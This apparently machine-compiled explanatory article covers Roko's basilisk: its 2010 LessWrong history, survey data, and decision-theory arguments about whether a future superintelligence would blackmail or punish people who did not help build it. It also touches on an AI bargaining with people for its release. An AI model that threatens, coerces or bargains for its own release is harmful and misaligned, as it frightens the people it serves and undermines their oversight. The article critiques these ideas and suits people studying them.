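# Appeasing an Imagined Future AI in Online Communities and Belief Movements

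## What does it mean to appease an AI that does not exist yet?

Anticipatory appeasement means changing one's behaviour now to win favour or avoid punishment from an artificial intelligence (AI) that one expects to exist later. The phrase is a description, not an established research term. The best-known argument for such behaviour is Roko's basilisk, the idea that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist and did not help create it. A user of the web forum LessWrong posted it in 2010. Versions of this idea now appear in jokes about chatbots, in private fears and in the doctrine of at least one church.

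A person appeases a future AI when they predict that it will exist, expect it to judge people by how they treated it, its forerunners or its cause, and act differently now because of that expectation. The imagined AI is usually far more powerful than any in use today. Predicting such an AI without expecting to be judged is only a forecast, and fear of its judgment matters in its own right but is not appeasement unless it changes what the person does. The hardest part for an outsider to check is whether the expectation changed the person's behavior, since someone who says "please" to a chatbot may well say it to everyone.

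People hold the idea with very different degrees of seriousness, and it helps to sort them by what they stake on it.

| Degree | Example | What the person stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | A user thanks a chatbot and tells friends that this will count when the robots take over. | Nothing |
| Cheap hedge | A user who doubts the whole story says "please" to the chatbot anyway, just in case. | A few words |
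| Felt obligation | An engineer leaves her job to help build advanced AI because she fears punishment for standing aside. | A career, savings, peace of mind |
| Organised creed | A church prepares for rule by machines and wants its members to count as friends. | Money, time, reputation |

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer known for work on self-driving cars, founded a church called Way of the Future. Its online manifesto suggested that machines might need to see "who is friendly to their cause and who is not", according to the Eternity News article *One robot to rule us all*. In a more joking example, a press release for a song by the singer Grimes assured listeners that future AI overlords would now "be less likely to delete your offspring". Joking and hedging can be hard to separate, because a person can laugh at the idea and still keep saying "please" just in case. People who joke about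 appeasement do not necessarily move on to more serious forms of it.

### Superintelligence, LessWrong and dangerous ideas

The AI in these stories is usually a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as any mind that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of thinking that matters to them. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) adopts this definition, which no existing system meets. The definition covers ability but not motives. For example, the paperclip maximiser, a standard example in the field, is a hypothetical AI devoted to producing paperclips, and nothing in that goal calls for rewarding people who helped it. Appeasement therefore depends on the further assumption that the AI would care who had helped it.

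Much of the early discussion took place on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, launched it in February 2009 as an offshoot of Overcoming Bias, a blog written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. His long series of essays on clear thinking, "The Sequences", gave the forum much of its vocabulary. The rationalist community is the looser network of people around the forum, related blogs and local meetups. It overlaps with the AI safety community, the researchers, organisations and forum members who work to prevent harm from advanced AI, but many people belong to only one.

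LessWrong's users are mostly secular, with 67% of the 558 respondents to a 2023 survey calling themselves atheists. That is part of what drew scholars of religion to the basilisk. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler (2018) treats the expectation of a superintelligence with purposes of its own as "implicit religion", a term for commitments that take a religious shape among people who do not regard themselves as religious. She notes that the argument draws on older religious reasoning and that it caused anxiety on the forum. The resemblance to religion does not show how many forum members believed the argument, or how firmly.

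Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The blueprint of a nuclear weapon is an obvious example, but several of his less obvious types fit the basilisk better. One is the "knowing-too-much hazard", in which possessing some information makes a person a target. In Roko's argument, the AI punishes only people who had heard of it. Bostrom also observes that blackmail cannot begin until the victim learns of the threat. If the basilisk argument were sound, telling someone about it would expose that person to punishment.

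Bostrom excluded false information from his definition of an information hazard because the ways it does harm are mostly obvious. This subject needs a wider definition that includes false information, because an unsound argument can also terrify a reader. The Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong, keeps Bostrom's restriction to true information in its entry on the term, but gives as one example an idea that causes great mental harm. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress such ideas often backfire, since secrets attract attention.

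### Reducing AI risk and caring about AI welfare

People who work to reduce the risks of AI also predict a very powerful system and may also rearrange their lives around the prediction. Unlike appeasers, they do not expect the system to treat people differently according to whether they helped it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that expects a superintelligence outside human control to be incompatible with human life. On this view, switching on such a system before solving alignment (the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend) is irreversible, because nobody could afterwards regain control or change its goals. If this view is right, people who helped the AI would die along with everyone else.

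If loyalty to a future AI would not protect anyone, the useful work is preventing such a system, delaying it or getting its goals right beforehand. Someone who accepts Roko's argument instead has a reason to hurry the AI along. Both motives can lead to the same act, such as donating to an AI laboratory, and one person can have both. A rough test is whether the person would still do it if no future AI could ever find out. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe would carry on, while someone seeking protection would have no reason to.

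The same test separates appeasement from concern for the welfare of AI systems. Some people think an AI might be able to suffer, now or in the future, and avoid treating it cruelly for its own sake. If a chatbot were going to disappear tonight, leaving no record of any conversation, they would still have a reason to be kind to it. Precautionary politeness, meaning courtesy to present chatbots as insurance against how a later AI might treat the user, would lose its point, because without a record it could not protect the user.

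### Pascal's wager and its machine version

The reasoning behind appeasement is much older than computers. In *Pascal's Wager*, a passage from the unfinished *Pensées*, the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal grants that reason cannot settle whether God exists and asks what a person stands to gain or lose by betting either way. A person can bet for or against God, and God either exists or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. Each has a counterpart in the argument for appeasing a future AI.

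| Choice and fact | Pascal's outcome | Outcome with a future AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on it, and it is real | Infinite happiness | Favour, or escape from punishment |
| Bet on it, and it is not real | A finite loss at most | Wasted effort |
| Bet against it, and it is real | Misery | Punishment |
| Bet against it, and it is not real | An ordinary life | An ordinary life |

To compare the two bets, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results, which gives the bet's expected utility. Let *p* be the probability that God exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* writes the three outcomes other than salvation as finite numbers *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, so that the calculation becomes:

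- betting for God: *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁ = ∞
- betting against God: *p* × *f*₂ + (1 − *p*) × *f*₃ = a finite number

Betting for God is the better choice if the probability *p* that God exists is above zero, however small, so partial doubt doesn't defeat the argument. The argument fails for someone who sets the probability at exactly zero or declines to assign one at all.

Pascal's wager carries over to a future AI most directly in its imbalance between a small, certain sacrifice now and an enormous, uncertain consequence later. People are persuaded mainly by the size of that consequence, with little evidence. The pressure to choose also carries over. When Pascal's imagined opponent says the right course is not to bet, Pascal answers, "It is not optional. You are embarked." In Roko's version, hearing the argument commits a person to the bet, and doing nothing afterwards counts as betting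 against the AI.

Pascal's wager offers an infinite prize, eternal happiness, but an AI inside a physical universe would presumably have limited resources, so the stakes would be finite. Whether to help it then depends on the odds. If helping requires a sacrifice *c*, and refusing brings a loss *L* with probability *p*, then helping is the better choice only when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. A threat with one chance in a trillion of coming true has to be more than a trillion times worse than the sacrifice needed to prevent it.

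Large enough threats can meet even that condition, and philosophers call the resulting puzzle Pascal's mugging. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits it to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. A stranger threatens an astronomical punishment unless the victim hands over some resources. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but multiplies the tiny probability by the vast harm and hands them over. In the paper's example, the victim is a paperclip maximiser, an AI that gives in to someone who threatens to eradicate paperclips on a cosmic scale. Many people take the puzzle as a reason to distrust the calculation, since anyone could exploit a person who followed it by threatening a large enough harm. A future AI, unlike the mugger, has made no demand, so the person who appeases it has to imagine the threat as well as believe it.

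Philosophers have usually regarded "many gods" as the most important objection to Pascal's table. The table has one column for God's existence, but there could be many gods with incompatible demands. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. James Cargile later showed that it is easy to multiply the candidates, since for every real number one can imagine a god who likes contemplating that number above all else. Pascal's defenders reply that some gods are more probable than others, because a long tradition supports them or because a perfect being is the simplest hypothesis.

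Neither reply helps the machine version much. No tradition supports one unbuilt AI over another, and an AI that punishes people who held back is no simpler than one that punishes people who rushed. LessWrong users have proposed rival superintelligences meant to stop the basilisk. A defender could say that an AI with a motive to reward its helpers is more likely than one with a motive to harm them. That would be a reason to favor one imagined AI over another, but it requires a separate argument about what a future AI would have reason to do.

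Pascal's wager reasonably assumes that betting on God does not affect whether God exists, but an AI will exist only if people build it. Those who help out of fear make its arrival more likely, and if everyone refused, there would be nothing to fear. One person's help may change the odds very little, so this does not settle what an individual should do, but it makes appeasement a strange policy for a group.

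Two further objections to Pascal's wager apply at least as strongly to appeasing a future AI. William James suspected that God might not reward people who believed for mercenary reasons, and an AI clever enough to judge everyone's past could presumably recognise flattery. Terence Penelhum argued that a plan which condemns honest unbelievers is immoral, and that anyone who adopts the belief on those terms becomes complicit in it. Helping to build a machine because it might torture people who do not help looks like a clearer case of complicity than going to Mass.

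The more someone does to appease a future AI, the more they stake on the wager. Pascal's opponent objects, "I may perhaps wager too much", but the objection is weak when the stake is as small as being polite to a machine. Pascal even claimed that the believer gains in this life by becoming honest, humble and generous, and a user might similarly think courtesy is a good habit whatever machines turn out to be like. The objection is stronger for the engineer who gives up her career, because she has staked much more.

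Pascal also meant something more demanding than a single act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wagering for God means adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until death. Pascal advised unbelievers to begin by acting as if they believed, "taking the holy water, having masses said", and expected belief to follow. An occasional "thank you" to a chatbot falls far short of this, though a church with regular observances comes closer. Whether the habit would lead to belief is a psychological question, and critics doubt it would even in Pascal's own case, since a person could follow his advice fully and still not believe.

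### What kinds of source exist

Most evidence about appeasement in practice comes from people's own words. Forum posts are the largest source. They are good evidence of what people argued because they preserve exact wording and often dates, but authors and moderators delete some posts, and the people who post don't represent everyone who reads. Later posts fill some of the gaps. For example, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky's account of why he objected to spreading possible information hazards. Memoirs and personal blogs describe motives and fears in more detail, but people usually write them long after the event, when nobody can check them.

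Journalists have covered the basilisk since at least 2014, and some of the most detailed recent reporting follows the criminal cases around the Zizians, a fringe offshoot of the rationalist community. Court reporting can establish what people did and what prosecutors allege, but it is weaker evidence of why they did it, and it concerns a tiny and extreme group. A few surveys exist, including one from 2016 of LessWrong's current and former readers that drew 3,083 responses and asked about the basilisk. Respondents to such surveys choose to take part, and a question about worry does not measure how people act.

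The scholarly literature is small and mostly interpretive. Singler's article draws on Reddit threads, wiki pages and press coverage as well as academic work. In *There's a Basilisk in the Bathwater* (*Religions*, 2024), Isbrücker suggests that a focus on extreme utopian or dystopian outcomes may obscure larger facts about the technology. These studies can explain why the story takes the form it does, but they do not measure how many people believe it.

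No study measures how many people act on the belief that a future AI will judge them. The surviving material is also a poor guide to how common each of the four degrees is, because some leave much more evidence than others. Jokes are widespread online, and a church has a manifesto and a founder whom reporters can interview. A person who quietly gives money or changes career out of fear may leave no trace unless they later write about it or end up in a clinic or a courtroom.

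## What happened when the idea was posted on LessWrong in 2010?

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko published a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". Eliezer Yudkowsky deleted it within hours, and Roko then took down everything else he had written on the forum. Cached copies and screenshots survive. The two fullest accounts, LessWrong's own wiki page on the affair and the RationalWiki article *Roko's basilisk*, both come from interested parties. RationalWiki's editors are harshly critical of the forum. The wording is better established than the motives, because both accounts quote the same key passages but differ over what people believed.

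### A threat aimed at donors

Roko was a well-regarded contributor and an intern at LessWrong's parent organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI wanted to bring about a superintelligence that preserved human values, and asked the public for donations. The day before, in *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden*, Roko had complained that people who support the most effective causes take money and attention away from friends, partners and children, who retaliate, while the billions of strangers who each benefit slightly give nothing back. He mentioned strained relations with his own family. He also described a leading figure in work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) whose partner wanted that person to do less of it.

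In the second post, Roko imagined a "positive singularity", in which an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent and uses its power well. This AI, he wrote, "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than 100% of their disposable income to reducing them. Donors who foresaw the punishment would give more, making the good outcome more likely. The AI could not reach back in time, but it might punish simulations of the people who had given less. Roko conceded that this would be unjust, but he thought a utilitarian calculation could recommend this kind of injustice, since people die every day that such an AI does not exist.

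Roko's version of the threat was narrower than most later summaries, which extend it to anyone who has heard of the AI and failed to help. In his version, people who ignored existential risk could look forward to "a world of fun and plenty", while a large share of existing donors, "say, the least generous half", might end up in a living hell. He thought giving more out of fear would backfire by making a donor an even likelier target, presumably because it shows that threats work on them.

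Roko proposed the "quantum billionaire trick" as a way out. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky favoured, everything that could happen does happen in some branch of reality, so anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in at least one branch. If the buyer has firmly resolved to give all the winnings to AI research, some version of the buyer makes an enormous donation, and Roko thought this would count as keeping their side of the bargain. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". If he meant it, he was himself appeasing the AI by buying lottery tickets.

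When another commenter objected that the probability of such an AI was less than one in a billion, Roko replied that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake, which could outweigh odds that small. Pascal's wager uses the same reasoning, but with an infinite reward rather than a finite one.

### An argument against building the AI

The AI in the post followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a design Yudkowsky had sketched. A superintelligence built this way would work out what humanity would want on fuller reflection and pursue that rather than a fixed list of goals, leaving room for moral progress. Yudkowsky had already called the proposal obsolete, but people around SIAI still discussed it as a plan in 2010.

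Roko combined CEV with another of Yudkowsky's ideas, timeless decision theory, in which an agent treats its own choice as linked to other agents' predictions of it, even across time. Together they seemed to permit acausal blackmail, in which an agent threatens a target it cannot contact. The threat works only because the target predicts what the agent would do. Another contributor, Stuart Armstrong, had posted about the concept that March, but Roko made the well-meaning AI the blackmailer. He reasoned that nobody should build an AI to serve humanity's considered wishes if it would torture its own supporters.

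In the comments, a user called Gerard objected that threats of torture would produce "a bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob storming the gates of SIAI" and would not increase donations. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted SIAI to replace CEV with a goal that would not let the AI punish people working to reduce existential risk.

RationalWiki's editors introduce the argument as a reason to give money to AI projects, and many later writers have done the same. Further down, the editors acknowledge that Roko was partly trying to expose a flaw in CEV. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* attributes the mistake to a misreading of Roko's conditional claim that if people build this kind of AI, it will punish donors who held back. Roko considered that punishment intolerable and concluded that people should not build the AI. Someone who takes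 the AI's arrival for granted may instead conclude that they should donate.

The correction is right about Roko's purpose, but a reader who thinks the AI will be built anyway can accept the conditional, agree with Roko that the AI is a bad idea, and still feel threatened. The post was also easy to misread because it described a scheme for protecting donors, while Roko's clearest statements against CEV were in the comments.

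### Yudkowsky's reply and the deletion

Roko wrote in the thread that the idea had already given someone at SIAI nightmares. Yudkowsky replied angrily, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He then warned in capitals against thinking "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that might blackmail you, because only that could give them a motive to carry out the threat. An AI gains nothing by threatening people who have no idea what it would do. He wrote that the sensible policy was to accept mutually beneficial deals with distant agents and ignore every attempt at blackmail.

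Yudkowsky said he banned the post because it could give people nightmares and could give distant superintelligences a motive to act against anyone foolish enough to think about them so closely. He doubted that anyone that foolish knew enough to be at risk, and was not sure that he did either. Elsewhere in the discussion, he pointed out that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI opposed to the one Roko had imagined.

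By RationalWiki's account, he deleted the post and all its discussion within four hours. He wrote in a notice that the post had caused psychological damage to some readers, and that this was reason enough to remove it even if none of it was true, "which is hopefully the case". He told users to drop the subject and said he would remove any further comments on it.

### Five years of deletions

For some months users called the missing text "the Forbidden Post". One commenter had compared the idea to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", about images called basilisks that destroy the minds of people who see them. In early 2011 a user named cousin_it was the first to use the name "Roko's basilisk".

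The ban covered rebuttals as well as the argument itself. Moderators periodically deleted comments from old threads, leaving pages full of "comment deleted" markers, though some allusions and some discussion of press coverage stayed up. A user could lose a comment without knowing it. In December 2010, in an unrelated thread titled *Best career models for doing research?*, one user described wondering why a comment about Roko's post had drawn no replies, then finding that it had been deleted without warning. The user had asked in that comment for a chance to edit it if it crossed a line. Another participant doubted that the lack of warning was deliberate.

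The most extreme protest came the same month from waitingforgodel, in *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*. This user had promised to respond to each act of censorship with a message meant to raise existential risk very slightly by encouraging harmful regulation. The user also planned a website that would display posts as moderators deleted them. The promise was itself an attempt at blackmail. Yudkowsky did not give in, consistent with the policy he had recommended in July.

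The restriction loosened well before it ended. About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and argued about the basilisk there. In November 2014 the webcomic xkcd mentioned the basilisk, and a LessWrong thread, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, drew 234 comments. Users joked openly about the basilisk there, and one suggested a page explaining what they thought of it.

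LessWrong published such a page in October 2015. *A few misconceptions*, posted on 5 October to draw attention to the page, said that the ban was no longer in effect, although moderators could still remove poor-quality discussion. It is unclear whether someone had formally lifted the ban earlier. It had nominally lasted a little over five years.

### What Yudkowsky said he had feared

Yudkowsky gave his fullest explanation on Reddit in 2014. He wrote that he was "caught flatfooted" and shocked that someone who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had "promptly posted it to the public Internet". It seemed obvious to him that an AI based on CEV would never torture people, so he had passed over Roko's own scenario and thought about the whole family of similar arguments, any of which somebody might manage to repair. He wrote that he deleted the post because he was afraid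 "some unknown variant of it might" be dangerous. He considered the probability that the idea was true irrelevant, since nobody stood to gain from reading it.

Yudkowsky wrote this four years after the event, when the affair had become an embarrassment, but his 2010 reply supports him on the main point. Roko's blackmailer was the benevolent AI itself, whereas Yudkowsky wrote about "distant superintelligences" in general and expected a friendly AI to cancel out their threats. He did treat blackmail by some future AI as a possibility worth guarding against, but that is different from believing that the AI his own institute hoped to build would torture its donors.

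In his 2010 reply, however, Yudkowsky did not clearly say that Roko was wrong, and he later admitted that he should have made clear that his anger did not mean agreement. A reader who saw only the capitals and the deletion could reasonably have concluded that he believed the argument. In 2010 he listed readers' nightmares first among his reasons and said he was deleting the post because of psychological damage, but in 2014 he wrote almost entirely about the danger of an undiscovered variant.

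### How many users accepted the argument?

The ban was one man's decision, and he did not accept the basilisk argument himself. Outside writers often took the ban as proof that LessWrong users believed in the basilisk. According to LessWrong's wiki page, none of the outside accounts that describe users as seriously worried had offered any evidence besides the ban.

The comments under the original post are the closest thing to direct evidence from 2010. Both LessWrong's page and *A few misconceptions* describe commenters as mostly rejecting the argument, usually because an AI that already existed would gain nothing by punishing people for the past. Defenders of the forum wrote both accounts five years later, but RationalWiki's editors also report that the deleted comments contained extensive refutations. They add that some commenters complained that merely reading the post had put them in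 greater danger. After the deletion, at least two users who had read the post wrote that the worry about its dangers was justified. Someone can think an idea is false and still consider it too risky to spread, as Yudkowsky did.

Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, wrote that "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously." He also remarked that people who made confident claims about believers did not seem to know any. This was an informed impression, not based on a count. RationalWiki's editors had some contrary evidence, because distressed readers had emailed them asking for help. But some of those readers were frightened by the argument even though they considered it silly, so even a full count of worried readers would not show how many people believed it.

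The ban made these questions harder to settle because sceptics could not publish their objections on the forum and outsiders could not read the ones already made. Believers who thought the idea endangered its readers would also hesitate to discuss it in public. A count of the surviving comments could therefore miss both sceptics and believers.

The only numbers come from a survey of current and former readers that ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016, according to the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. In the survey, 1,469 people answered a question on whether Roko's argument was correct.

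| Is Roko's argument correct? | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its conclusions do not apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

The 5.1% may be too high. The survey's analyst noted that a few per cent of respondents will agree to almost anything, and eight of the people who answered "yes" had also said they did not know what the thought experiment was. Only about half of those who called the argument correct thought such ideas were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which is strange if they expected an AI to punish them. The figure could also be too low, since believers might have skipped the question or lied to avoid ridicule, though the analyst found few signs of skipping.

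The middle answer is the hardest to interpret because a person could choose it if they thought the logic was valid but a premise was false. That person would have no reason to fear the AI or help it, so adding the two "yes" rows together would greatly overstate belief. Respondents also answered nearly six years after the post, and only about a fifth of those who said where they had read the argument had read it in Roko's own words. The survey is therefore better evidence about the wider readership in 2016 than about the forum in July 2010.

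The survey also roughly indicates whether believers acted on the argument. People who called it correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to MIRI. The analyst suspected that general concern about AI explained much of this link, and warned that a single false answer could distort the amounts. The 75 believers donated $6,601 in total, an average of less than $90 each, whereas the AI in Roko's post demanded everything they could spare.

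## Would a future AI have a reason to punish people who did not help it?

A future AI would probably have no reason to punish people who did not help it. By the time it could punish anyone, they would already have helped or not, and punishing them would use resources without changing that. Roko tried to overcome this objection with ideas from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Those ideas are serious and some are unfinished, so the argument deserves a careful answer.

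### How agents can cooperate without contact

The reasoning starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs here are in dollars.

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You get 10, they get 10 | You get 0, they get 15 |
| You defect | You get 15, they get 0 | You get 1, they get 1 |

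You earn more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If they cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating earns you 10*p* on average, while defecting earns 15*p* + (1 − *p*), or 14*p* + 1, which is always more. Two players who both reason this way end up with $1 each instead of the $10 each they would have earned by cooperating.

This is the reasoning of causal decision theory (CDT), which evaluates an action only by what it causes. CDT is the standard theory among academic decision theorists, and it fits common sense, since your choice cannot change the choice of someone in another room. But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, with the same information. The copy will make the same choice as you, so you will both get $10 or both get $1. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that you should therefore cooperate. They wrote the paper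 at MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky developed his own decision theory. They acknowledge that many decision theorists would defect even against a perfect copy.

Cooperation can be the better choice even if the other player is not a perfect copy of you. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of an AI whose programmers can predict its choices with 90% accuracy. If the other player matches your choice 90% of the time, cooperating earns you an average of $9 and defecting earns $2.40. With these payoffs, cooperation is better whenever the match rate is above 62.5%.

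Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) builds on this idea. An agent using TDT chooses as if it were setting the result of its reasoning wherever that reasoning happens, including in the mind of anyone who accurately predicts the agent. The cryptographer Wei Dai then developed updateless decision theory (UDT), in which the agent also chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation it might face, before considering which situation it is in.

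Two such agents could cooperate across centuries without communicating, provided each knew enough about how the other decides. They would do it for gain, not out of kindness. Soares has used the example of an agent playing against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The rock "cooperates" whatever the agent does, so the agent defects and takes the $15.

### How Roko turned cooperation into a threat

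In one thought experiment, Alice is alive today and Bob is an AI that someone will build later. Bob is programmed to do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she hates if she did not. Alice has read his program. If she is certain that someone will build him, she seems to have a reason to leave him the money, even though he does not exist yet and has never contacted her. In this scenario, known as acausal blackmail, Bob influences Alice only through her prediction of what he will do.

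Alice's money would help create Bob, and Bob's punishment would later harm her or a simulation of her, both through ordinary cause and effect. The unusual part is that Bob's later decision is supposed to influence Alice's earlier one. Under TDT or UDT, Bob can treat Alice's accurate prediction as a copy of his own reasoning, much like the copy in the prisoner's dilemma. He can then reason that if he is the kind of AI that punishes, Alice will have foreseen it and paid. Roko thought such an AI would particularly target people who had considered the argument, because they were better able to simulate its thinking.

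If Bob used causal decision theory, the blackmail would fail. He would treat Alice's decision as already made and would not waste resources on punishing her for it, and Alice could learn this by reading his program.

For the threat to give a real person a reason to help, several things have to be true together:

- Someone builds a superintelligence that would have preferred to exist sooner, or to have been more certain to exist.
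- The AI takes account of how people predicted its choices, as well as what its choices cause.
- People alive now can predict it so well that their behaviour depends on what it will really do.
- Those people give in to the threats they predict.
- The AI can punish them, or can punish simulations whose suffering they care about.
- No other possible AI poses an opposite threat of similar weight.

### What would the AI gain by carrying out the threat?

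Suppose that people's past help is worth 100 units to the AI and that punishing those who held back would leave it 1 unit worse off. If the help came, the AI has 100 units if it punishes no one and 99 if it punishes. If the help never came, it has 0 if it punishes no one and −1 if it punishes. The AI therefore ends up with 1 unit less if it punishes, whether or not the help came.

A defender of Roko's argument will reply that this is CDT reasoning, and that the AI should ask which policy would have served it best. If people could read its policy in advance, the AI would get 99 from a policy of punishing, because people would be frightened into helping, and nothing from leaving them alone. The reply is correct only if people can tell an AI that would punish them from one that only seems likely to. The table compares the two cases, where *H* is the help people give because they imagine a punishing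 AI.

| The AI's policy | People can read it accurately | People cannot tell a punisher from a bluffer |
|---|---|---|
| Really punish | 99 | *H* − 1 |
| Bluff | 0 | *H* |

The right-hand column describes the actual situation, because nobody can inspect the program of an AI that does not exist. Whether people help depends on how frightened or sceptical they are, whatever the AI eventually decides to do. An AI that bluffs therefore gets the same help as one that punishes, without using resources to punish anyone.

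Between these two extremes, whether punishing is worthwhile depends on how far the AI's true policy affects people's behaviour. If an AI that really punishes is more likely to receive the help than one that bluffs, by a margin *d*, then punishing is worthwhile only when 100 × *d* is greater than 1, so *d* must exceed 1%. That threshold is low, and it would be lower if the help were worth more or punishing took fewer resources. But people's fear counts towards *d* only if they would have been less afraid of a bluffing AI.

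Yudkowsky made the same point on Reddit in 2014. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player most wants to win the other player's trust and cooperation, then defect anyway. The blackmailing AI would defect by letting people believe in the torture and never carrying it out. To rule that out, a person would need very detailed knowledge of the AI's mind. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to make themselves a target even if they tried.

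Some worried LessWrong users answer that they do not need to understand the whole AI, only the small piece of reasoning that determines whether it punishes people, which they think is simple enough for a human to follow. But the AI could follow the same reasoning and then reject it, just as a person can understand a con artist's plan without adopting it. To know that this reasoning will control what the AI does, someone would have to know the rest of its mind well enough to rule out anything that would override it.

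Even a very small dependence might be enough if the stakes are very large. Soares considered this for a related case, in which people try to bargain with an AI before deciding whether to release it. He thought a superintelligence could become confident, to within one chance in 10²⁴, that the people had not detected whether it would keep its word. That level of confidence requires about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide, and the AI could study its makers at length. He did not prove this, but the evidence would at least point in the right direction, because the people would in fact have been guessing.

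### What happens if people refuse?

Even an AI whose mind people could read would gain nothing by threatening someone who was going to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein give an example with the roles reversed, in which a human researcher blackmails a wealthy AI that trades stocks. The researcher has the AI's program, can predict its choices perfectly, and has written a computer virus that, once released, will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

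An AI using causal decision theory (CDT) pays once the virus is out, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher releases the virus because they expect the AI to pay. If the AI had a firm policy of refusing, the researcher would foresee the refusal and not release the virus.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which sets out a later theory in the same family as TDT and UDT, describes a similar case. An imaginary agent called Fiona receives a blackmail letter demanding $1,000. She refuses to pay, even though the letter's arrival shows that the blackmailer wrongly predicted she would. Agents who would pay attract such letters, so she does better overall by not being one of them.

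Some people fear that they heard of the basilisk too late to commit to refusing to comply. An agent that chooses by policy does not need to have committed earlier, because it does now what it would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

This is a problem for Roko's argument. An AI that uses CDT has no motive to punish. An AI that uses TDT or UDT might have one, but only against people who would give in, and the same theories give people a reason to refuse. A person who used CDT and was certain of being punished for not helping would help, since helping now would cause better treatment later. But that certainty would not depend on what the AI actually planned, so the AI could still bluff.

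A person can refuse a demand some of the time instead of always. Yudkowsky has described how he would do this in the ultimatum game, in which two people divide $10 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. He considers $5 fair. If the other player demanded $6, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $5 on average (6 × 5/6), and would have done better to ask for half. For any larger demand *x*, the probability would be slightly below 5/*x*.

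Under this policy, Yudkowsky would average about $3.33 against someone who refuses to lower the demand, less than the $4 he would get by always giving in, but nobody could profit by demanding more than $5 from him. He was discussing "commitment races", in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other does, rather than the basilisk, but the rule extends to a pure threat. If a person owes the AI nothing, the fair amount to give is zero, so the rule becomes never to give in.

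Refusal deters the AI only if the AI expects it, and a frightened person might give in despite having resolved not to. The point about bluffing applies even to someone who would hand over everything they owned, because the AI would gain nothing by punishing them unless their decision depended on whether the AI would really do so.

### What if another AI punishes the helpers?

The threat also assumes that only one possible AI matters. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a future AI will punish people who did not help it, and an equal chance that a rival will punish people who did. Suppose also that either punishment is as bad as losing a billion units, and that helping means losing 100. In this case, the expected loss is 1,100 units for people who help and 1,000 for people who do not, so the threat gives them no reason to help.

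- Someone who helps expects to lose 100 + (0.000001 × 1,000,000,000) = 1,100 units.
- Someone who does not help expects to lose 0.000001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000 units.

The two threats cancel out, so the options differ only in what a person gives up by helping. Making the punishment a thousand times worse raises both totals by the same amount and leaves the difference at 100. The severity of the punishment therefore doesn't affect the comparison, though people who fear the basilisk often say that a sufficiently terrible torture must outweigh everything else.

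The threats cancel out only if their chances are equal or very nearly equal. If the first AI's chance were two in a million, the expected loss would be 2,000 units from not helping and 1,100 from helping. In general, helping is better only when (*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p*₁ is the chance that an AI punishes people who held back, *p*₂ is the chance that a rival punishes helpers, *L* is the loss from being punished, and *c* is what a person gives up by helping. When *L* is enormous, even a tiny difference between the chances could determine which choice is better.

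If two AIs are competing to be built first, anyone who helps one delays the other, which then has the same supposed motive for revenge. Someone who wants to appease a future AI must donate to a particular laboratory or project without knowing which AI will eventually be in a position to judge them. Defenders of the argument say that almost any AI would prefer to exist, whereas an AI that punishes its own helpers would be peculiar. That distinction does not rule out a rival AI, which could punish people for helping its competitor.

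A preference for existing also gives an AI no reason to punish anyone afterwards, for the reasons above. The rival-AI objection is therefore weak if someone already accepts that one AI has a good motive to punish and the other does not, but it is much stronger when there is no good evidence that either has a motive. Giving in might also attract further threats, since it shows that threats work. Andrew Critch's *Acausal normalcy* offers some reassurance, arguing that agents reasoning about one another at a distance would tend towards shared norms.

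### Pascal's mugging

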